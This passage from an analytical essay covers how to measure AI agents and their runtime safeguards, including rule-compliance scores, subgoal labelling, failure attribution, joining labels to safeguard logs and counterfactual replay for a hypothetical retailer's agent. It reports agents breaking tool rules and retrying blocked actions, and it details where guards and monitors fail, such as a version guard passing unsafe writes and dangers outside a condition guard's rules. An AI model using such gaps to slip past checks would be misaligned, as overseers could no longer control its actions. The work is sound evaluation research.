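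A run gets a compliance score for each of the three categories of violation. Each score starts at 1, and every serious violation subtracts 0.30 and every minor one 0.15, down to a minimum of zero. The run's overall score is the average of the three. Across ten combinations of model and harness, average compliance ranged from 0.34 to 0.77, and average task completion from 0.54 to 0.82. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest compliance but one of the lowest completion scores.

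Liu and colleagues do not report the share of completed tasks that contained a violation, but their average compliance scores imply a minimum. A run without violations scores 1 and no run scores below 0, so an average of 0.30 means that at most 30% of runs had no violations. Among runs that were at least 80% complete, average compliance ranged from 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in the OpenClaw harness. At least 70% of Sonnet's runs in this group and at least 24% of Gemini's therefore contained a violation. These averages come from a subset of the tasks, and the paper's appendix gives the highest completion threshold as 60% instead of 80%.

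Many of those violations may have been minor. For each role in a task, the benchmark's annotators listed one or more acceptable sets of tools and marked every other tool as either forbidden or unnecessary. Scoring by rules avoids penalising agents for taking steps in a different order, but it still penalises valid actions that the rule writers did not anticipate, such as an extra lookup to confirm a customer's identity.

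The compliance score also doesn't adjust for the length of a run. Four serious violations reduce a category's score to zero whether the agent made ten tool calls or a hundred. Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions, and that combinations which completed more work tended to comply less. This could be partly because an agent that does more has more opportunities to break a rule. Moving ChatGPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex raised completion from 0.66 to 0.76 and lowered compliance from 0.53 to 0.34, but the model also took many more actions in Codex. Violations per action would show whether it broke rules at a higher rate there or only took more actions.

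However, changing the harness can improve both measures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in Claude Code than in OpenClaw on completion (0.82 against 0.74) and compliance (0.43 against 0.34).

### Progress through subgoals

Some steps break no rule but bring the agent no closer to its goal. Dividing a task into subgoals lets an evaluator record how far the agent got and where it stopped. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) divides security tasks into four phases. Two models each scored 91.67% in the first phase, but 27.05% and 76.66% in the third. A safeguard or an aid meant to help the weaker model would be of little use in the first phase.

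*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For every step in a set of recorded trajectories, people identified the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels.

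The models' final scores were often close, but their trajectories differed. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 76.4% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 74.8%, a gap of about five tasks. Sonnet averaged 108.7 steps per task and Sol averaged 53.3. Sonnet spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A limit on repeated actions might have prevented most of those steps, and the outcome score would not have changed.

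This method needs tasks that divide into a natural sequence. A model drafted the subgoals for OSWorld-Pro, people corrected them, and the researchers left out tasks whose subgoals did not depend on each other. Each subgoal names an application, so an agent could lose credit for a valid shortcut, such as editing a file from the command line instead of opening the named program. Because a subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it, an agent that later undoes its work keeps the credit.

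### How well models judge steps

Labelling OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per task. To test whether a model could do the same work, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label all the trajectories at its highest reasoning setting, which cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. The human figures below compare each reviewer's first, independent labels with the final ones.

| What the judge had to get right | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
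|---|---|---|
| Step: average over the four labels (F1) | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Step: which subgoal the agent was working on (F1) | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: whether the subgoal was feasible (F1) | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: whether the step made progress (F1) | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: whether the step completed the subgoal (F1) | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoal: whether the agent ever completed it (% correct) | 94.1 | 95.6 |
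| Task: share of subgoals completed (100 minus average error) | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at recognising that the agent has finished a subgoal, but much worse at judging whether a particular step helped. It also labelled only 5.1% of cases as infeasible, while people labelled 15.3%. An evaluator could reasonably use the model to measure progress through a task, but using it to decide which steps were mistakes would be risky.

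Some disagreement is unavoidable because the labels involve judgement. An agent that opens several menus to look for an option may be exploring sensibly or wandering, so judges are more likely to penalise exploratory steps than any other valid behaviour. An edit that adds a feature and introduces a bug can count as progress or not, depending on what the judge emphasises.

Judges also need evidence about the opportunities an agent had. Guo, Xu and colleagues score recovery only in trajectories with an earlier error to recover from, and mark the rest "not applicable". Scoring those trajectories as zero would make the models with the fewest errors look the worst at recovery.

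An evaluator then has to combine the step scores into one score for the trajectory, and the method affects the result. If 19 steps score 1 and the last deletes the customer's account and scores 0, the average is 0.95 and the minimum is 0. Bouchard and Chauhan faced this choice when they tested whether a model's confidence at each turn could predict success. For one small model on telecom tasks, ranking runs by first-turn confidence put a random successful run above a random failed one only 23% of the time, while ranking them by average confidence over all turns did so 73% of the time. The uncertainty intervals are often wide, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the choice between averaging and using one turn could clearly reverse a conclusion. For harmful actions, an evaluator should normally report the worst step's score as well as the average.

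### Finding the step that decided the outcome

When a task fails, an operator usually wants to know which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define this step precisely in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later actions adjust. If the task would then succeed, they call the mistake decisive. When a trajectory has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

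The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. They chose the labels by reading and discussion, so the counterfactual in the definition remains a judgement. In 2025 the best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, but the exact step in only 14.2%.

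The best results from 2026 are much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first links each step to the later steps that use its output. A model then lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one example, step 12 retrieves a table of film rankings, step 16 overlooks an entry while comparing two rankings, and step 19 reports five shared films instead of six. The method correctly traces the wrong count to step 16.

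| Model running the method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When: responsible agent | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.9% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 69.0% | 70.7% | 77.7% |

The researchers were testing their own method, although it found the exact step more often than seven alternatives did with all three models. With 184 failures, the 95% interval around 52.7% runs from about 45% to 60%.

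The 80.3% comes from 300 text trajectories in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose labels have a firmer basis. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step, and kept only the cases in which the task then failed. But inserted errors seem to be easier to find. When given the whole log and asked for the decisive step, GLM-5.2 identified it in 17.9% of the failures in the original benchmark and 69.7% of those in the new one. A retailer whose agent makes errors that nobody inserted should expect results closer to the lower figures.

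A method's accuracy at naming the responsible agent is a poor measure of its accuracy at naming the responsible step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a trajectory, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. The retailer has only one agent, so the responsible agent would be the same every time.

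Once the retailer has identified a decisive step, it can check the decision log to see whether a safeguard evaluated that step, whether the safeguard fired and whether the harness enforced the verdict. If all three happened, the agent probably failed to find another way to finish the task. Each case needs a different fix. A method that finds the exact step half the time is too unreliable to sort failures this way automatically, but it can give an analyst a good place to start reading.

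The best place for a safeguard may be later than the earliest decisive step. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step 5 and issues the refund at step 12, correcting step 5 would let the task succeed. Stopping the refund at step 12 would also prevent the loss, and a check there might catch wrong refunds with other causes.

### Joining step labels to safeguard records

Step labels mark where the agent went wrong, and the decision log records where each safeguard fired. Matching them by task and step number gives four counts for each safeguard: errors where it fired, errors where it did not fire, and the same two counts for steps without an error.

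Suppose the retailer labels a random sample of 500 tasks. These tasks contain 10,000 tool calls, of which 200 are errors, including 15 wrong refunds and 4 wrong changes to customer records. The approval prompt fires on every write call, so the table uses the approvers' refusals instead.

| Safeguard | Error, fired | Error, silent | No error, fired | No error, silent | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
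|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | 80 | 120 | 220 | 9,580 | 40% | 2.2% |
| Refund-limit rule | 0 | 15 | 0 | 485 | 0% | 0% |
| Approvers' refusals | 3 | 1 | 9 | 387 | 75% | 2.3% |

The detection rate is the safeguard's recall, and the false-alarm rate is its false positive rate. Both depend on which errors count. The schema check is meant to catch malformed calls, not well-formed calls about the wrong customer. If 90 of the 200 errors were malformed calls, it caught 80 of those 90, or 89%. All 15 wrong refunds were under the limit, so the refund rule correctly did not flag them. The table shows that the retailer has no runtime check for wrong refunds below the limit.

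Some of these rates are almost useless because they are based on so few errors. The approvers' 75% comes from four errors, and its 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. To narrow that interval, the retailer could label every refusal from all 10,000 tasks and a larger sample of the approved calls, then weight the counts to match the full traffic.

Labels have to describe the action the agent proposed, before any safeguard intervened. If labellers see only the actions that ran, they will miss the mistakes a safeguard blocked, and the safeguard won't be credited for catching them. Labellers also shouldn't see the safeguard's verdict. The injection classifier judges the text the agent reads rather than the action it proposes, so its verdict should be joined to a label for that text. The label for the agent's next step then shows whether an injection that got through had any effect.

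None of these rates measures how much a safeguard contributed to task success. Comparing the success rates of tasks in which the safeguard fired and tasks in which it didn't can be badly misleading. Suppose a fifth of the retailer's tasks are hard, and that 35% of the hard tasks and 75% of the easy ones succeed. Suppose also that the schema check fires at least once in 60% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and that its firing has no effect on the result.

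| | Tasks per 10,000 | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check fired | 2,000 | 51% |
| Schema check silent | 8,000 | 71% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of hard and easy tasks. Comparing only tasks of the same difficulty would remove it, but the retailer would need to know how hard each task is. A useful safeguard can similarly look harmful because it fires mainly when something is already going wrong. To learn whether a firing changed the result, the retailer would have to change the verdict at that step and rerun the rest of the task.

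Studies that relate step scores to outcomes have a similar limit. Yin and colleagues found that models with better trajectory scores also gave better answers, but the same judge marked both. Guo, Xu and colleagues found that step-level scores improved their predictions of task scores, though both sets of scores came from the same trajectories. Good steps probably lead to good results, but neither finding shows how much success would improve if a safeguard corrected a given kind of step.

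### When the labels are wrong or the step doesn't matter

A judge that seems accurate can still distort the table, because errors are rare. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the retailer's 200 errors and 98% of its 9,800 error-free calls. It then flags 180 real errors and 196 error-free calls, 376 in total. The schema check fired on 72 of the real errors and, if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the check's, on about 4 of the error-free calls. The check's measured detection rate is therefore about 20%, half the true 40%. Its measured false-alarm rate hardly changes.

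A person can fix most of this by re-reading the 376 calls the judge labelled as errors, which is far less work than labelling all 10,000. That leaves 180 real errors, of which the check caught 72, or 40% again. The person should also read a sample of the other calls to estimate how many errors the judge missed. If the judge and the safeguard are similar models, they may overlook the same errors, making the safeguard look better than it is. Re-reading only the calls the judge flagged would not reveal this.

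Cost is a more serious objection for an operator who wants labels for every task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, and model judges as expensive and sometimes unreliable on long trajectories. At the 27 minutes per failure that Who&When required, labeling the retailer's 500 tasks would take about 225 hours. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the text of each step into numbers, and a smaller model then picks out the suspicious step. The paper reports better accuracy than existing methods based on language models, at much lower cost. Rules cost even less once written, so an operator can run them on every trajectory and keep model judges and people for the steps that rules can't settle.

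A step can also look bad without doing any harm. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows for this, because a trajectory may contain many mistakes that don't cause the failure. HarnessAudit takes points off for redundant tool calls, which may delay the task by only a second. If the retailer counts such steps as errors, a safeguard will seem to miss many steps that it had no reason to stop.

An agent can also do something wrong without affecting the result, such as opening another customer's record on the way to a correct refund. The retailer therefore needs separate labels for steps that were unauthorised, steps that put the result at risk and steps that only wasted time. It should judge its permission checks against the unauthorised steps, its verifiers against the risky ones and its limits on repetition against the wasteful ones.

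## Replaying from the step where a safeguard acted

Counterfactual replay can show whether a safeguard's intervention changed how the task ended, which step labels can't show. An evaluator returns the task to the moment before the safeguard acted and reruns the rest several times with the intervention and several times without it. The result describes one verdict in one task, whereas deletion and substitution change a safeguard's verdicts across a whole benchmark.

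### The procedure

Suppose the retailer's injection classifier withheld an email at step 7 of a task. The retailer would then do the following in a test copy of its systems:

1. Restore the agent's context, the customer database and everything else the task uses to their state just before step 7.
2. Withhold the email, as the classifier did, and let the agent finish the task. Do this k times.
3. Restore the same state, deliver the email instead, and let the agent finish. Do this k times too.
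4. Score every continuation and subtract one average from the other.

With Yⱼ for the score of the j-th continuation, the effect at step t is:

Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σ Yⱼ(verdict enforced) − (1/k) × Σ Yⱼ(item let through)

The runs in step 3 supply the outcome of an action the safeguard stopped, which the log lacks. They should be scored on both task completion and harm, because one block can prevent harm and also make the task fail. Both sets of runs should have the same limits on steps and tokens, as in a similar comparison in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026). Otherwise one set might do better only because it had more steps or tokens. Jarmak also recommends recording which branch each new event belongs to, since a log that mixes events from incompatible runs can still look consistent.

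The invented results below come from two of the classifier's firings, with 20 continuations each way.

| Email | Outcome scored | Withheld | Delivered | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real injection | Wrong change to a record | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | −25 points | −47 to −4 |
| Harmless | Task completed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −30 points | −53 to −3 |

On average, the first firing prevented a quarter of an incident and the second prevented nearly a third of a task completion, though both intervals are wide. Because firings differ, the retailer would learn more about the classifier's average effect by replaying many firings a few times each than by replaying one firing many times. If delivering the 40 intercepted injections led to a wrong change in a quarter of all continuations, the classifier prevented about ten incidents. The retailer previously had to guess that share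 when judging whether the classifier was worth its false alarms.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that re-running an agent from one step also redraws all of its later random choices, so comparing a single run with the safeguard to a single run without it would show very little.

### Why the original run is a poor baseline

Comparing the new continuations with the original recorded run could halve an evaluator's work, but it can mislead. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured by how much in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs from agents doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer, keeping only failures that tended to recur when the agent tried again. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run.

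When Canale and Soulis restored a random step and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Comparing replacement actions only with the recorded failures would have credited them with successes the agent could have had anyway. The researchers therefore subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent's own action runs again from the same step. On that measure, the best model's corrections raised success by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically clear.

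In one of the failed runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five of its continuations failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund. With so few runs, the second result could be chance, but only the comparison with the placebo gave a reason to suspect that the correction did harm.

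### Intervening at every step

Replaying a run from the steps where a safeguard fired shows whether those firings helped, but not whether the safeguard should have fired at other steps. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this gap by intervening separately at every step of a run except the last.

They recorded 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks. In AppWorld the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, in ALFWorld it does household tasks described in text, and in WebShop it buys products from a simulated store. At each step the researchers tried four interventions, each of which inserts a message before the agent's next action:

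- **Reflection:** the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work so far in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected action if it finds a fault.
- **Help from a stronger model:** DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action.
- **Guidance from memory:** an adviser compares the run with notes on earlier failures.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, or roughly 11 steps per run with four interventions at each.

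Li and colleagues report average changes in score instead of counts of runs helped and harmed. But an AppWorld task either succeeds or fails, so some counts can be worked out from the averages. The most damaging intervention, applied at a random step, turned 14% of Gemma's successful runs and 32% of Qwen's into failures, and left the rest unchanged. Intervening once in every run raised Qwen's success on ALFWorld from 52.5% to 69.0%, so at least 35% of the runs that had failed must have succeeded with the intervention. The same policy lowered Qwen's success on AppWorld by 9.9 points, so it made at least 15% of the previously successful runs fail.

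Direct counts are available from a smaller experiment. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares paired runs of a question-answering agent with and without interventions. In one set of 100 tasks, interventions rescued 7 and ruined 11, so the other 82 ended the same way. Whether an intervention helps overall depends on how often the agent fails without it. If p is that failure rate, r the share of failing tasks rescued and d the share of successful tasks ruined, intervening raises the success rate only when:

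p × r > (1 − p) × d

An intervention that turns 10% of failures into successes and 10% of successes into failures helps an agent that usually fails and hurts one that usually succeeds.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor on their table of outcomes to decide when to intervene, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor improved on the unassisted agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Some of this gain came from giving the agent a second attempt. On ALFWorld, rewinding finished runs with the monitor raised Gemma's score by 10.7 points. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rewinding to the same steps and continuing with no message, 5.0 points remained.

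The table also shows that the best step for an intervention often differs from the step where the error occurs. In AppWorld runs that could be rescued, the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third of the run, while the most helpful interventions came in the middle. The model's uncertainty signals were moderately good at identifying failing runs, but their ranking of steps within a run was almost unrelated to how much intervening at each step would help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents with the same estimated risk of failure differed in whether intervening helped them. On ALFWorld, training a monitor to predict the benefit of an intervention instead of the risk of failure cut its regret (its shortfall from the best available choice) from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small.

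### From steering to safeguards

Li and colleagues studied how to steer agents towards finishing their tasks, so their percentages do not measure what safeguards contribute. Their interventions were messages, which could not block an action. They also scored agents only on the task. If an intervention had stopped an agent from opening another customer's record, and the agent had then failed a task it would otherwise have finished, they would have counted only the failed task.

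The design does carry over. A retailer can force a refusal at steps where its safeguard did not act, to find blocks that would have helped. It can also replay successful tasks as well as failed ones, to measure the harm its safeguard does. But testing every step of 100 tasks, with five continuations that include the refusal and five that don't, would take 20,000 continuations. With ten steps left on average, they would need about 200,000 tool calls, as many as the retailer's agent made in all 10,000 of its tasks. Testing only the 80 or so write calls in those 100 tasks would take about 8,000 tool calls.

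A second experiment by Canale and Soulis more closely resembles a runtime check. Five models supervised recorded runs and saw each refund, cancellation, email or other irreversible action before it took effect. Each model could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. In the 62 runs heading for failure, their interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. In 25 runs heading for success, each supervisor intervened one to eight times, which had almost no effect on the results.

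That is much less damage than Li and colleagues found, but Canale and Soulis kept only successful runs that succeeded again in at least 80% of replays, and such runs probably tolerate an unnecessary intervention better than most. Their supervisors also substituted a new action, while a typical safeguard only blocks the original one and leaves the agent to find an alternative.

### Replaying verdicts on fixed actions

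An evaluator who only wants to know which of several safeguards judges actions best can run every safeguard on the same recorded actions, without rerunning the agent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) did this for guards that check whether an action is still valid when it takes effect.

The problem arises when something changes between an agent's decision and its action. The retailer's agent might read that an order has not been refunded and decide to refund it. Before the payment goes out, a colleague might add a note to the order, in which case the refund is still correct, or might issue the refund, in which case the customer would be paid twice. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard:

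- A global guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
- A version guard blocks it if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- A condition guard checks again whether the facts that justify the action still hold.

The researchers wrote 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and paired changes that made an action unsafe with changes that did not. Three small open-weight models produced 3,456 proposed actions. The researchers replayed these under every guard, both in a simulator and on a real PostgreSQL database. They also ran a scripted test of 3,520 decisions per guard, with 1,600 harmless changes and 1,600 dangerous ones. The precision figures below are calculated from the rates they published.

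| Guard | Scripted test: harmless changes blocked | Scripted test: precision of blocks | Model proposals: unsafe writes | Model proposals: safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 39.3% | 0% |
| Global | 100% | 50% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Version, number recorded by the harness | 80% | 56% | 0% | 31.5% |
| Version, number written by the model | 80% | 56% | 4.9% | 33.4% |
| Condition | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

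The last two columns are shares of all proposals, including those with no change. Three of the guards prevented every unsafe write, so a test with only unsafe changes would have ranked them equally. They differ in how they handled the harmless version of each change.

The researchers chose the ratio of harmless to dangerous changes. If harmless changes outnumbered dangerous ones by 19 to 1, the version guard's precision would be about 6% instead of 56%.

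Replaying real proposals also exposed a fault in one version guard, which relied on the model to copy the version number it had been shown. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. When a dangerous change happened to move the record to the number the model had written, the guard found a match and let the action through. This made 14.7% of that model's decisions unsafe. The scripted test missed the fault because its proposals always contained the correct number.

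The condition guard scored perfectly only on conditions that someone had written down. In tests of five dangers outside its rules, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, the guard allowed all five every time. The global and version guards, which need no list of dangers, blocked three of the five but missed the other two, which left the record's version unchanged.

### What the agent does after a block

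Like shadow mode, a verdict replay is reliable only up to the first verdict that differs from the original run.

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that had become unsafe, told the model about each block in one of four ways, and counted how often it proposed the same action again on its next move.

| What the model learned | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
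| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

A verdict replay would give all four designs the same score because they block the same actions. The designs are very different when each retry has a downside for the agent, or when the safeguard misses a few attempts in every hundred.

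The two kinds of replay work well in sequence. To test a lower refund limit, the retailer can first apply it to its 10,000 recorded refunds, which takes seconds and no calls to a model. If the verdict changes in 200 tasks, the retailer can then restore a sample of those tasks at the first changed verdict and run the agent from there, once with the old verdict and once with the new one. The other 9,800 tasks need no replay because their verdicts stay the same under the new limit.

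### Checking that the restored state is right

Re-running the agent requires restoring its environment, and a faulty restoration can be hard to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so nothing else varied. The restored copies had the same hashes as the originals, and five copies of each state behaved identically. But the copies behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 at a 20% failure rate.

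The snapshots had left out the random number generator's state. Saving it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unaltered restored run with the live one and publishing how often they agree. The final grades never differed here, so it is unclear how often such faults change an agent's results. Canale and Soulis restore a state by repeating every recorded action, and continue only if each result matches the original exactly.

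When the agent is a language model, the evaluator often can't repeat a run exactly, particularly if another company hosts the model. The evaluator then needs many runs to check that restored and live tasks have similar results on average. Even identical model files may produce different outputs on different hardware. Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same scenarios and random seeds on two sets of hardware. The models chose the same action on both in at least 96% of cases, but one model wrote the same version number in only 57%.

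### Outside effects, new models and missing events

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. A replay that starts after a payment has left the company can't bring the money back, and it may send the money again if it is set up carelessly. Jarmak notes that a restored local state can be consistent even though a later action has already affected another system. The retailer therefore has to replay against a stand-in for its payment provider, and the accuracy of the results depends on how closely the stand-in matches the real provider.

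People are harder to replace in a replay. After an email is withheld, a real customer might send it again, phone or give up, and a simulated customer may be more patient. An approver who has already seen a request can't judge it afresh. Some methods also fill gaps in the environment with guesses. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes later steps when it has a program that can run them, and predicts them otherwise. An evaluator should keep predicted outcomes separate from observed ones. The replay template in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, has a field that marks each branch as executed, validated or estimated.

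Changes to the model limit how long a recording stays useful. If the vendor has retired the version that made the recording, the retailer can run both sets of continuations with the new version. The difference between them then measures the safeguard's effect on the new model, which may be what the retailer wants to know. But the replay still starts from situations the old model reached, and the new model might never reach them.

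Replay also needs a step where the safeguard acted, and the refund-limit rule has never fired. The retailer can create such a step by inserting a $1,000 refund into some recorded tasks and running them with the rule on and off. Suppose the refund goes through in 18 of 20 continuations without the rule and in none with it. The rule then prevents 0.9 wrong refunds per attempt. The retailer has to estimate how often such attempts occur from real traffic, and seeing none in 10,000 refunds is consistent with any rate up to about 3 in 10,000. The rule may therefore prevent between 0 and 2.7 wrong refunds per 10,000, and more replays would not narrow that range much.
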